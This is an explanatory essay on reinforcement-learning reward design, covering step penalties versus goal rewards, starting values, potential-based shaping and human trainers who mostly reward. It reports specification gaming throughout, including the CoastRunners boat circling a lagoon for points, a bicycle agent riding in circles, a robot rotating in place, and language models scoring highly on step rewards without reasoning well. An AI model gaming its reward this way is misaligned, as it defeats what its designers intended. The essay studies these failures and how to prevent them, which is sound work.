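Untried actions can look better even without penalties. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, every estimate starts at 1, and γ is 0.9. Its first action earns 0 and leads to a state with an estimate of 1, so the estimate for that action falls to 0.9, while those for untried actions stay at 1. As the agent revisits the same states, estimates fall further, to 0.81 and then 0.729.

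Koenig proves that this agent makes the same choices as one that receives −1 for every action and whose estimates start at −1. An estimate of 0.9 for the goal-reward agent corresponds to −2 for the penalised agent, 0.81 corresponds to −3, and so on. Until it first reaches the goal, the penalised agent also behaves the same whether its estimates start at −1 or at 0. The O(n³) bound therefore also applies to the goal-reward agent, although it never receives a negative reward and every successful episode has a total of +1.

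There is a more general link between rewards and starting values in continuing tasks with discounting. Suppose one agent receives r for each step, and another receives r + c. Let k = c/(1 − γ), and let every estimate of the second agent start k higher than the first agent's. When both take the same action, the second agent's new estimate is

Q + k + α × [r + c + γ × (max Q′ + k) − (Q + k)],

where Q is the first agent's old estimate and max Q′ is its best estimate in the next state. The terms containing c and k inside the brackets are c + γk − k = c − (1 − γ)k, which is zero. The second agent's new estimate is therefore still exactly k above the first agent's. Since all its estimates are higher by the same amount, it ranks the actions in the same way and makes the same choices at every step, provided that the two settle ties alike.

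Subtracting 1 from every reward at γ = 0.9 therefore has the same effect as raising every starting value by 10. This supports Sun and colleagues' argument that lowering all rewards makes a new learner overestimate what it hasn't tried. In a task that ends, the two changes are no longer exactly equivalent, because lowering the rewards also favours shorter episodes.

The sign of a reward thus matters only in relation to the starting estimate. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat calculate the threshold in *Reward function and initial values*. If every ordinary step gives a reward r, an agent that never reached the goal would have a return of r/(1 − γ). If the agent's estimates start above this threshold, each action it tries falls in value, so it explores. If they start below it, each action rises in value and the agent repeats itself, which the paper describes as "moving round in circles". If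 they start exactly at the threshold, the agent moves at random until it finds the goal.

With zero starting values and γ = 0.9, the three cases look like this:

| Reward for an ordinary step | Dividing line | Early behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −10 | tries new actions |
| 0 | 0 | moves at random |
| +0.1 | +1 | repeats earlier actions |

Matignon and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 maze, where a simulated mouse received 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise. Its moves went in the intended direction only 60% of the time, and it chose randomly on 10% of its turns. Positive starting values helped it find the cheese sooner in the first trials. In later trials they slowed it down, because it kept exploring after finding a good route, and higher starting values made this worse. Matignon and colleagues show no results for negative starting values, because the mouse took too long to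 reach the cheese.

Rewards can also change sign within a single task. Matignon and colleagues trained an agent to swing a pendulum upright, using the height of its tip as the reward, which is negative below the pivot and positive above it. With zero starting values, their analysis predicts that the agent will explore while the pendulum hangs low but repeat its earlier choices once the pendulum is above the horizontal, where it still has to learn to balance. They called the result disappointing. A reward of 1 near the top and 0 elsewhere was hard to learn from with zero starting values, but much easier when the estimates started at 0.1.

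### Comparing step penalties with goal rewards

Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022), in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, compared a step penalty with a goal reward in a chain of 60 states. The agent could move left or right and had to get from one end to the other. They counted how often the agent's highest estimate was for the correct action. The step penalty did much better than the goal reward, and a combination of −1 per step and +1 at the goal did about as well as the penalty alone.

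Sowerby and colleagues relate learning speed partly to the action gap, the difference in value between the best action in a state and the next best. A larger gap makes it easier to tell which action is better while the value estimates are still inaccurate. In the chain, the smallest gap was 0.0024 with the goal reward, 0.0485 with the step penalty and 0.0509 with both combined.

Far from the goal, a wasted move delays the agent's arrival by one step. With the goal reward, this reduces the return by γ^59 × (1 − γ), because the final reward of 1 arrives a step later. With the penalty, it reduces the return by γ^59, because the agent receives one more penalty. At γ = 0.95, the reduction is therefore 20 times as large with the penalty.

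But a goal reward of 20 would create the same gap as the penalty, and it wouldn't help an agent with zero starting values to explore. The agent's estimates would all be 20 times as large as with a reward of 1 but in the same order, so it would make the same choices. So the size of the gap can't be the main reason the penalty works better here. The explanation based on starting values, which Sowerby and colleagues also give, fits this comparison better.

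They also found that more frequent rewards don't always help. When they put 19 subgoals along the chain and reduced the penalty at each from 1 to 0.7, the agent learned more slowly than it did with only the step penalty and goal reward.

Evidence from more complicated learners is harder to interpret. In *Effects of Sparse Rewards of Different Magnitudes in the Speed of Learning*, Vargas, Andjelic and Barati Farimani (2020) trained a simulated robot arm to slide an object to a target. The usual reward was 0 at each step when the object was at the target and −1 at every other step. Vargas and colleagues added a penalty or bonus at randomly chosen training steps, then tested the robot without these additions.

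Extra penalties improved performance up to a point, but larger or more frequent ones made it worse. The best result came from an extra −5 on about half of the steps before success, and an extra −1 on every step also did well. Bonuses of +1 reduced performance, and when more than half of the steps had one, the robot almost stopped learning.

The training method weakens this evidence for negative rewards. The robot also learned from failed attempts by treating the place where the object ended up as the target. About 80% of its training examples were successes relabelled in this way, always with a reward of 0. With a bonus of +1 on every step, real failures also had a reward of 0, so the robot could no longer tell them from the relabelled successes. Vargas and colleagues expected better learning if the relabelled successes had also been worth 1. They also trained with only one random seed, so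 some of the differences between conditions may be luck.

In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) used both kinds of reward in Mountain Car, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They extended the valley on the left, so the car could easily get lost there, and estimated values with a neural network. They mainly asked whether sending the car back to the start at random moments helps.

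In the extended valley, resets helped when the only reward was +1 at the goal, as long as they were not too frequent. With −1 per step, resets made little difference, and very frequent ones were slightly harmful. In the ordinary valley, where the car finds its way out fairly reliably, resets did not help with either reward. The simplest explanation is that finding the goal was the main difficulty in the extended valley under the goal reward, and that the step penalty largely removed this difficulty.

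Zhou and colleagues did not set out to compare the two rewards, though, and they tuned the learner separately for each. The learning rate was 40 times as high with the step penalty, and the amount of random exploration and the network's update schedule also differed. Comparing learning speeds directly would therefore mix the effect of the reward with the effects of these settings.

### Random moves and chance outcomes

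Most practical agents sometimes act at random, which makes their starting values less important. Suppose an agent has settled on the long route, which it values at +2, and acts at random 10% of the time. Half of its random choices at the fork pick the short route, so it takes that route about once in 20 attempts. If it learns from the total reward for each walk, one such walk raises its value for the short route to +5, and it then prefers that route.

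Escape is much harder when the better route requires several unusual choices in a row. If the agent must leave its familiar path at four successive junctions, each with two exits, the chance of doing so on one attempt is 0.05^4, or 1 in 160,000.

Lim and DeJong, in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning*, tested a task of this kind, in which the agent started between two goals, worth 10 and 1. To reach the better goal, it had to choose the same action every time, and even then each step had a 20% chance of failing. Any other action led towards the lesser goal and almost always worked. Agents that started with pessimistic estimates and made 10% of their moves at random quickly settled on the lesser goal and took an extremely long time to leave it.

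Agents that moved entirely at random learned faster than these, because Q-learning can estimate the value of good actions while the agent follows a different policy. Agents with optimistic starting values learned faster still, and their advantage grew with the length of the chain.

In a simpler task with only one goal, however, Lim and DeJong found that optimistic agents learned more slowly than agents whose estimates started at varied low values, because the high estimates took many tries to come down. Agents whose estimates all started at exactly zero did no better than random agents.

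Starting values don't affect what an agent tries if it always acts at random. Zhou and colleagues also ran Q-learning in large grids with zero starting values and a reward only at the goal. Agents that moved at random 100% of the time learned faster than those that did so 60% or 80% of the time. This is consistent with Koenig's analysis, in which the estimates don't help the agent choose actions until it has found the goal.

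Chance outcomes weaken the effect in another way, because one unlucky result can make a good action look bad. Suppose the short route normally gives a total reward of −5 but gives −20 when it floods, which happens one time in ten. Its average is −6.5, still better than the long route's −8. An agent that learns from whole totals with α = 1 will eventually meet a flood, set its estimate for the route to −20 and never take it again. With α = 0.1, a flood would lower an estimate of −6.5 only to −7.85, and the agent would keep using the route. Lim and DeJong prove more generally that if the starting values are optimistic and the learning rate is small enough, an estimate is unlikely to be far below the true value after any given update.

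### Neural-network estimates

When an agent stores its estimates in a table, it can lower one without changing the others. A neural network computes all its estimates from shared weights, so a penalty for one action can also lower the estimates of actions the agent has never tried.

For example, in a very small model, each route's estimate is the sum of a shared number and a number of its own, all starting at zero. The agent takes the long route, receives −8, and moves both of that route's numbers a quarter of the way towards −8, so each becomes −2. The long route's estimate is now −4, but the short route's has also fallen, to −2. In a table, an equal change to the long route's estimate would have left the short route's at 0. The untried short route still looks better, but by 2 instead of 4.

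Sharing weakens the effect of positive totals in the same way. A total of +2 would raise the long route's estimate to 1 and the short route's to 0.5, so the agent would still repeat the long route, but its advantage would be smaller. How much of the effect remains in a real network depends on how similarly the network treats the two options. The Mountain Car results suggest that a step penalty can still make exploration easier with a network, but Zhou and colleagues did not vary the network's starting estimates. They attribute the difference to the penalty giving the network something to learn from on every move, which could help even if untried actions gained no advantage.

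## Rewards that can be collected in a loop

In most of the examples so far, an agent kept repeating a poor option because it hadn't tried a better one often enough, and more exploration would have helped. But sometimes repeating a behaviour earns the most reward, and an agent that explores more is then more likely to discover that behaviour.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around its starting point.

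On one half of each circle the agent approached the goal and collected rewards, and on the other half it moved away and lost nothing. If each metre of approach earned a reward of 1, a circle with a radius of 20 metres would earn 40 every time round, because it takes the agent 40 metres towards a distant goal and 40 metres back. Riding straight to a goal 400 metres away would earn 400 once, the same as ten circles. Human trainers who praise more than they criticise can create the same kind of loop.

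### When a loop pays

A positive loop is a sequence of steps that returns to its starting state and gives a total reward above zero each time round. If the loop has n steps, each step has a penalty of p, and the bonuses along the way add up to b, then one circuit gives a total reward of b − np. The loop is therefore positive if b is greater than np.

Take the 5-step route with a success reward of 10 and a step penalty of 1, which has a total of +5. To help the agent find the goal, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every step that brings it closer. Walking straight to the goal now earns 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. But a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs only 1, so going back and forth earns 1 each time. If the episode can last at most 100 steps, the totals are:

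| Behaviour | Total without the bonus | Total with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 5 | 20 |
| Go back and forth 47 times, then walk to the goal | −89 | 67 |
| Go back and forth for all 100 steps | −100 | 50 |

With the bonus, the best policy is to delay reaching the goal for as long as possible. Without a time limit, there is no highest total, because one more loop always adds 1.

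The sign of an episode's total reward does not determine the sign of the reward for a loop within it. Without the bonus, the total is +5 but each loop gives −2, so the agent has no incentive to repeat it. A loop can also give positive reward in an episode with a negative total. For example, if reaching the loop gives −100 and the agent has time for only 50 circuits worth +1 each, the total is −50.

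A larger step penalty can stop the agent from gaining reward by repeating the loop. One trip back and forth earns a bonus of 3 and takes two steps, so the penalty has to exceed 1.5 per step. At a penalty of 2, each trip lowers the total reward by 1. Without the bonus, it would lower the total by 4, so the bonus still distorts the agent's choices, and the agent may accept a long detour for a small advantage. A larger penalty also gives the agent more reason to end the episode early.

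Discounting can make a positive loop worth less than going to the goal. At γ = 0.9, going back and forth forever has a return of about 5.8, while walking straight to the goal has a return of about 14.8. At γ = 0.99, the loop's return is about 50.8 and the goal's is about 19.4, so the same rewards can keep an agent away from the goal.

### Boats that go in circles

The best-known loop of positive rewards comes from the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*. Players get points for hitting targets along the course, but not directly for progress in the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise the score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

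The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute the circling to badly designed shaping rewards, which are extra rewards given on the way to a goal. They also argue that, in general, better learning algorithms make correct rewards more important, because a weak algorithm may miss an intricate way of collecting reward and end up closer to what the designer wanted. In the earlier examples, a better learner did better because the highest-earning option was also the one the designer wanted.

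*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a small version of the race. The agent gets 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and −1 for every step. It can repeatedly step onto an arrow tile and off again, earning 3 − 2 = +1 every two steps, or +50 in a 100-step episode. Sailing round the track earns the same amount, so the rewards favour neither behaviour, and which one the agent adopts depends on how it learns.

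A larger step penalty wouldn't help here, because every episode has the same length. At −2 per step, both behaviours would still total −50. A step penalty can discourage a loop only if the agent can stop incurring it, such as by reaching a goal. Leike and colleagues trace the problem to the form of the reward, which doesn't meet a condition that Ng and colleagues set out in 1999.

### Bonuses that cancel out

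The condition is the potential rule from the first section, in which moving from state s to state s′ earns a bonus based on their potentials, Φ(s) and Φ(s′):

bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

To see why this is safe, suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The bonuses add the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

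Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The same term remains in a task that never ends, because γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks towards zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In both cases, every policy's average return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the policies keep their order.

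Ng and colleagues prove the result using the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its average reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If Q(s, a) is the true value of action a in state s under the original rewards, subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = average of [r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

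This is the Bellman equation for the task with the bonus, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

On the 5-step route with γ = 1, the designer could set the potential to −3 times the number of steps left, which is −15 at the start and 0 at the goal. Each step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but each step back now has a penalty of 3. Walking straight to the goal still totals 20. A step forward and a step back together earn (−1 + 3) + (−1 − 3) = −2, the same as before the designer added any bonus. For the bicycle, the equivalent would be to subtract the same amount for each metre the agent moves away from the goal as it gains for each metre it moves closer.

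Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added bonus may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task. (Multiplying all rewards by a positive number does not change the best policy.) Even a bonus that the agent can collect only once can change it. For example, a bonus of 4 at a landmark on the 8-step route would raise that route's total from 2 to 6, above the short route's 5. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that language models write for other agents. A one-time bonus for a milestone prevents repeated collection but can still change which behaviour the agent prefers, while a bonus on every step can also favour longer episodes.

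Eureka and Text2Reward, two well-known systems that use language models to write rewards, don't restrict those rewards to differences of potentials. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that bad output from the language model can therefore change the best policy. It recommends using the model to supply the potentials instead, so that bad output can't have this effect.

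*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential must be zero in every final state. This includes states where the agent fails. Suppose the designer starts the potential at 0, raises it by 3 with each step completed, and correctly resets it to 0 at the goal. A ditch one step short of the goal also ends the episode, but the designer leaves its potential at 12. An agent that takes five steps and ends up in the ditch then gets −5 + 12 = 7, compared with 5 for reaching the goal.

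Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee still holds if the potentials change over time, so a designer can start with a rough guess and improve it during training.

### Potentials as starting values

These bonuses can affect whether the agent finds the best policy, although they don't change which policy is best. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding the bonuses has the same effect on learning as setting the agent's starting value estimates to the potentials.

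Suppose one agent receives the original rewards and its estimates start at Φ(s), while a second agent receives the bonuses as well and its estimates start at zero. The second agent's estimates are then lower by Φ(s). If both take the same action, the error that the second agent uses to update its estimate is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × (max Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) − (Q(s, a) − Φ(s)) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

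where Q now stands for the first agent's estimates. The right-hand side is the first agent's own error, so the gap between their estimates never changes. As with the constant shifts in the previous section, both agents rank the actions in each state identically, and under most common choice rules they behave identically too.

Low potentials therefore act like pessimistic starting values. Suppose the potential is −3 times the straight-line distance to the goal, and the fork between the two routes has a potential of −15. The long route winds a little but gets steadily closer to the goal, so its first step raises the potential to about −13. With the step penalty, that step earns about +1. If the agent's estimates start at zero and it tries the long route first, that route will then have the higher estimate. An agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate would never try the short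 route, even though the short route is still better.

High potentials have the opposite effect. Ng and colleagues note that a state's ideal potential is the best return the agent can get from there. In the two-route example, the best return from the fork is 5, so the short route's total becomes 5 − 5 = 0 and the long route's becomes 2 − 5 = −3. If outcomes vary by chance, the best option averages zero and every worse option averages less. The designer therefore gets the benefit of totals at or below zero without changing the task.

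A designer who knew these returns would hardly need to train an agent, so Ng and colleagues suggest estimating them. In a grid with a reward of −1 per step, where each attempted move advances the agent by about 0.8 squares on average, they use −d/0.8, where d is the distance to the goal. For a task with several subgoals, they base the estimate on how many the agent still has to reach.

With discounting, the individual bonuses can also be misleading. If the potential is −15 and γ is 0.9, standing still earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−15) + 15 = +1.5 on every step, so each step earns more than zero even after a step penalty of 1. But an agent that stands still forever collects a discounted bonus total of 1.5/(1 − 0.9) = 15, and an agent that walks to the goal collects the same 15 sooner. Standing still therefore gains nothing over walking, though an agent early in training may not have learned this.

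*RECREG* (2026), which studies safe exploration, compares two types of potential-based bonus in a grid task, one that uses an automated method and one based on cycles. The automated bonus slightly destabilised the main learning method, which then settled on a policy that wasn't the best. With a second learning method, it led the agent to the safest possible policy, which earned no reward. The cycle-based bonus improved both learning methods. The comparison covers only one task, but it suggests that the choice of bonus matters a good deal, and that an agent may not find the best policy even when the bonus preserves it.

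### Paying for a position or for a change

Many of these mistakes come from rewarding the agent for being in a good position when the designer wants to reward it for getting there. In *Sight Over Site*, Kuhlmann, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot to move to where it could see a target. During training it often rotated in place until time ran out, because one of its rewards was for facing the target.

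The sizes of the rewards explain most of this behaviour. Facing the target directly earned 0.2 per step and the step penalty was 0.05, so the robot could gain up to 0.15 on every step without going anywhere. Episodes lasted at most 100 steps, and running out of time incurred a penalty of 10. A robot that faced the target throughout would finish with a total reward of about 99 × 0.15 − 10 = +4.9.

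A successful episode earned considerably more, roughly 15 in all. Seeing the target earned 10, and each metre of approach to the best viewpoint, which was about two metres away on average, earned 2.5. Delaying success raised the total, but rotating until the end was not the best policy. The highest total would come from facing the target for most of the episode and then moving to the viewpoint just in time. A collision carried a penalty of 10 and ended the episode, so staying put may have been safer for a robot that couldn't yet navigate well. The behaviour probably arose because the reward favoured delay and the robot hadn't learned the best way to exploit it.

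The other rewards didn't have this problem. The reward for approaching the viewpoint depended on the change in distance, so it cancelled out if the robot went away and came back. The direction reward penalised facing away from the target five times as strongly as it rewarded facing it, so driving in full circles like the bicycle would have lost points. Kuhlmann and colleagues solved the problem by subtracting 0.5 whenever the robot had hardly moved for more than three steps, which turned the gain of 0.15 per step into a loss of at least 0.35. Rewarding changes in direction might also have worked, since the robot could then have earned the reward for turning towards the target only once.

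Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *ViStep-RL* that rewarding changes in a measure of progress is the only way to make the rewards sum to exactly zero over every loop that returns the measure to its starting value. They train agents to collect evidence from a series of images and then answer a question. A program checks which subgoals an agent has completed with valid evidence and scores its progress from 0 to 1.

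Let F(φ, ψ) be the reward when progress goes from φ to ψ. Chen and colleagues call a reward loop-neutral if it always adds up to zero when progress returns to where it began. Their theorem states that F is loop-neutral exactly when there is a function h such that

F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ).

Rewards of this form clearly cancel around a loop. For the other direction, let h(x) = F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x. Staying at 0 is itself a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0. Going from 0 to x and back must earn zero in total, so F(x, 0) = −h(x). Going from 0 to φ, then to ψ and back to 0 must also earn zero:

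h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0,

and rearranging this gives the formula.

Designers who only want to prevent loops with a positive total have more options, because a loop's total can also be negative. The reward Chen and colleagues use is the change in progress minus a penalty for each error, so a loop that contains an error has a negative total.

An agent can also collect reward repeatedly if it receives its current level of progress as a reward on every step. Suppose a task has five equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and the episode has ten steps. An agent that completes the first four subgoals on its first step and never answers gets 0.8 × 10 = 8. An agent that completes one subgoal every two steps, finishing on the tenth, gets 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + … + 1 = 5. The advantage of leaving the task unfinished grows with the number of steps. If the reward is instead the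 change in progress on each step, the first agent gets 0.8 in total and the second gets 1.

This comparison is between a fast agent that never answers and a slow one that does. If the fast agent answered on its second step and kept collecting the full reward of 1 until the end, it would get 9.8, so answering would be worthwhile. If answering ended the episode, the fast agent would get only 1.8, and the best policy would be to hold the evidence for nine steps and answer on the tenth, for a total of 8.2. Rewarding the level of progress therefore favours delay mainly when success stops further rewards.

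Chen and colleagues also compared the two rewards by training the same small vision-language model with each for the same number of updates. They counted a task as complete only if the agent supported its answer with valid evidence for every subgoal.

| Reward for progress | Completed, 500 test tasks | Completed, 200 held-out tasks | Subgoals verified, 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in progress | 25.8% | 15.5% | 51.8% |
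| None | 23.8% | 12.5% | 54.1% |
| Level of progress | 22.6% | 12.0% | 49.4% |

The gap of 3.2 percentage points between the first and last rows has a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points, so rewarding changes probably works better here. Rewarding the level did slightly worse than giving no reward for progress. But the agents rewarded for the level also verified the fewest subgoals, which we would not expect if they had learned to gather evidence and hold on to it.

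The learning rule may be part of the reason. It strengthens any action with a positive reward and weakens any action with a negative one. If the reward at each step is the agent's level of progress, then once the agent has completed a subgoal, even a step that achieves nothing has a positive reward, and the update makes that step more likely. If the reward is instead the change in progress, such a step has a reward of zero, and the update doesn't change its probability. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of changing which behaviour gets the most reward from the effect of changing which actions the updates strengthen.

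A similar problem can arise when a second model scores each step of a language model's reasoning. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), adding up these scores is a primary cause of models learning to get high scores without reasoning well. Judging each step by the lowest score still to come, instead of the sum, greatly reduces the problem, because extra steps with positive scores always increase the sum but can never raise the minimum.

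## Human trainers who reward more than they punish

Some agents get their rewards from a person instead of a formula. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to reward it and another to punish it. The program converts these presses into numbers such as +1 and −1. People who can't program can therefore teach an agent what they want. Most trainers reward more than they punish, so an agent that adds up the numbers may earn the most by going in circles, or may keep returning to places where the trainer has already rewarded it.

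### How often people give rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to mix flour and eggs in a bowl, transfer the mixture to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The robot used Q-learning with γ = 0.75, and participants used a slider to send it rewards between −1 and 1. All but one of the participants taught it the task.

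On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues first assumed this was because the robot improved over time, but most participants favoured positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still doing badly. Knox and Stone, citing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 article, report that 16 of the 18 participants did so.

Some participants said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. Others may have given up on punishment because the robot seemed to ignore it, since a Q-learning agent often shows no immediate reaction. Participants also used rewards as hints. Fifteen rewarded the empty bowl or tray on the shelf, presumably to get the robot to pick it up, but the learning rule credited the reward to the robot's last action.

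Knox and Stone found the same tendency among 27 people who had taught agents to play Tetris and 19 who had taught agents to solve Mountain Car, the task with a weak car in a valley. Of these 46 trainers, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris trainers' agents couldn't clear ten lines per game, so good play alone doesn't explain the tendency.

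Trainers may also intend rewards differently from how a learning algorithm interprets them. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* describes two experiments in which people trained virtual animals. A model in which people comment on individual actions fitted their feedback better than one in which people expect the learner to maximise its rewards.

Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards the goal, −0.5 for each step away from it, and an extra 5 for reaching it. These numbers are clear as comments on each step, since forward is right and backward is wrong. But if the agent adds them up, they create a positive loop, because a step forward and a step back together earn 0.5.

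### Agents that look further ahead

An agent with γ = 0 avoids this loop because it maximizes only the next reward, so it always steps forward. Knox and Stone had used this principle in an earlier system, TAMER, which learns to predict the trainer's reward for each action and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Other researchers who used human reward had also chosen low discount factors, mostly between 0.7 and 0.9. One team had used 0.99, but each step lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13% of its value. Nobody had remarked on the pattern. Knox and Stone suspected it was related to human reward being mostly positive, and tested this in two tasks.

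For the first, they trained new agents on each of the reward models that TAMER had learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers, using 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 episodes, and an episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top of the hill.

At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and the car never reached the top in the last 500 episodes. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 did. The agents had still learned from the rewards, since for every model they collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. Knox and Stone watched agents trained on five of the models at γ = 1, and each agent was going round a circuit. Many agents had performed well early in training and then rapidly got worse, so stopping training earlier would have produced better results.

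These rewards came from people who had trained agents with γ = 0, which respond only to immediate reward. Someone training an agent that also takes future reward into account might reward it differently.

In the second experiment, trainers therefore interacted with the agents whose discount factors were being compared. Volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, taught a simulated frog robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares. The shortest path took 19 moves, and the robot moved about every 0.8 seconds. Trainers knew that pressing a key rapidly sent a stronger signal, but not what numbers the keys stood for.

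Knox and Stone randomly assigned trainers to one of five discount factors. After exclusions, 42 trainers remained: 10 at γ = 0, 8 at 0.7, 10 at 0.9, 7 at 0.99 and 7 at 1. Each session lasted until the robot reached the water five times or made 300 moves.

The robot recalculated its value estimates for all 30 squares about 40 times per move, using its latest model of the trainer's rewards, so its behaviour was close to the best possible under that model. Poor performance would therefore come mainly from the robot's objective, not from slow learning.

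Knox and Stone's significance tests imply that the robot reached the water all five times for 10 of 10 trainers at γ = 0, 7 of 8 at 0.7, 5 of 10 at 0.9 and only 1 of 7 at 1. The groups are small, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 is too large to plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.0006).

Trainers seem to have noticed the problem. All ten trainers at γ = 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment than reward. One trainer at 0.9 wrote that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

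Within each group, every robot that never reached the water had received more reward relative to punishment than any robot that did. If trainers had only been reacting to performance, the failing robots should have received more punishment. The pattern is much easier to explain if the rewards were keeping the robots away from the water.

Because the grid has a limited number of squares, Knox and Stone could check each trainer's reward model for positive loops. Of the 42 models, 35 had at least one. With any of these 35, a robot that maximised its undiscounted total reward would never choose to reach the water, however large the reward for getting there.

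The seven models without a positive loop all came from trainers who had punished at least one and a half times as much as they had rewarded. None came from the γ = 0 group, so all ten trainers in that group had created positive loops. All ten still taught the robot the task, because at γ = 0 it considered only the immediate reward for each action, not the total it could collect by repeating the loop.

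### Making the goal a new start

A low discount factor also has a drawback. At γ = 0, the trainer has to show the agent what to do in each situation, and the agent learns nothing about the goal itself. Knox and Stone therefore looked for a way to use higher discount factors without causing the loops.

An agent in an episodic task collects no more rewards once it reaches the goal. When most rewards are positive, this penalises the agent for succeeding. Knox and Stone removed the penalty by making the task continuing. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start, and the rewards it received afterwards also counted towards its earlier actions.

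With the example rewards above, this changes the comparison between the 5-step route, the 8-step route and going back and forth:

| Behaviour | Total if the episode ends at the goal, γ = 1 | Average reward per step if the agent restarts |
|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 2 |
| Long route | 13 | 1.6 |
| Back and forth | no limit | 0.25 |

In the episodic version, the long route earns more total reward than the short one because it has more steps for the trainer to reward, and the loop earns more than either. In the continuing version, an agent with γ close to 1 in effect compares average reward per step, which is highest on the short route.

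Adding the same constant to every reward does not change this ranking, as the formula in the first section shows, so a trainer who is equally generous at every step is no longer a problem. Uneven generosity can still be a problem, because if the trainer rewarded one early move very heavily, a loop through that move could yield more reward per step than the route to the goal.

Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment with the continuing version. The robot reached the water five times for 14 of 20 trainers at γ = 0.9, 19 of 23 at γ = 0.99 (the highest rate of any group) and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The lower rate at γ = 1 is unsurprising because, without discounting, any behaviour that keeps earning positive rewards has an infinite return, so the agent can't rank one such behaviour above another.

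More reward was also no longer associated with failure. At discount factors up to 0.9, the more successful robots had received more reward relative to punishment, as we would normally expect. At 0.99 and 1, there was no clear relationship.

The episodic and continuing experiments took place at different times with different people, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. Knox and Stone got better evidence from a later experiment, in which they randomly assigned trainers to one version or the other. They used γ = 0.99 and added a pit that the robot had to avoid. The continuing version (15 trainers) did significantly better than the episodic one (16 trainers) on all three measures: how many robots reached the water ten times, how many attempts they completed, and how soon they first succeeded.

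Knox and Stone ran two further tests on the robots that had learned the continuing task. They first started the robots from each of ten squares off the usual path. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 robots reached the water from every square. They then blocked the usual path near the water. Nine of the 19 robots found another way, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1 and none at the lower values. Some robots may have gained useful experience of the other squares during training, which could explain part of the first result. But the second result fits the idea that the robots trained at γ = 0.99 had learned where the goal was, as well as which moves the trainer liked.

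### Updating only nearby states

A robot can recalculate the value of every square when there are only 30, but this becomes impractical in large tasks. Many common methods, including Q-learning, mostly update estimates for states near the agent. Knox and Stone therefore built a second robot that simulated paths of up to 40 steps from its current square and updated only the estimates along those paths.

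They compared the two robots in the continuing version of the original grid at γ = 0.99, with 22 trainers for the first robot and 19 for the second. On average, the first robot made 93 moves before first reaching the water, and the second made 272. The medians were 70 and 250. The second robot was also much less likely to reach the water ten times.

Knox and Stone suspect that positive rewards were part of the cause. All the estimates started at zero. When most rewards are positive, an update tends to raise an estimate, so the squares the robot updates most often end up looking best. The robot then stays near those squares and updates them again. If it never gets close to the water, the trainer can't reward the moves that would take it there.

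Zero is a very pessimistic starting value here, even though the trainer may consider it neutral. At γ = 0.99, a robot that collects an average reward of 0.5 per step forever has a return of 50.

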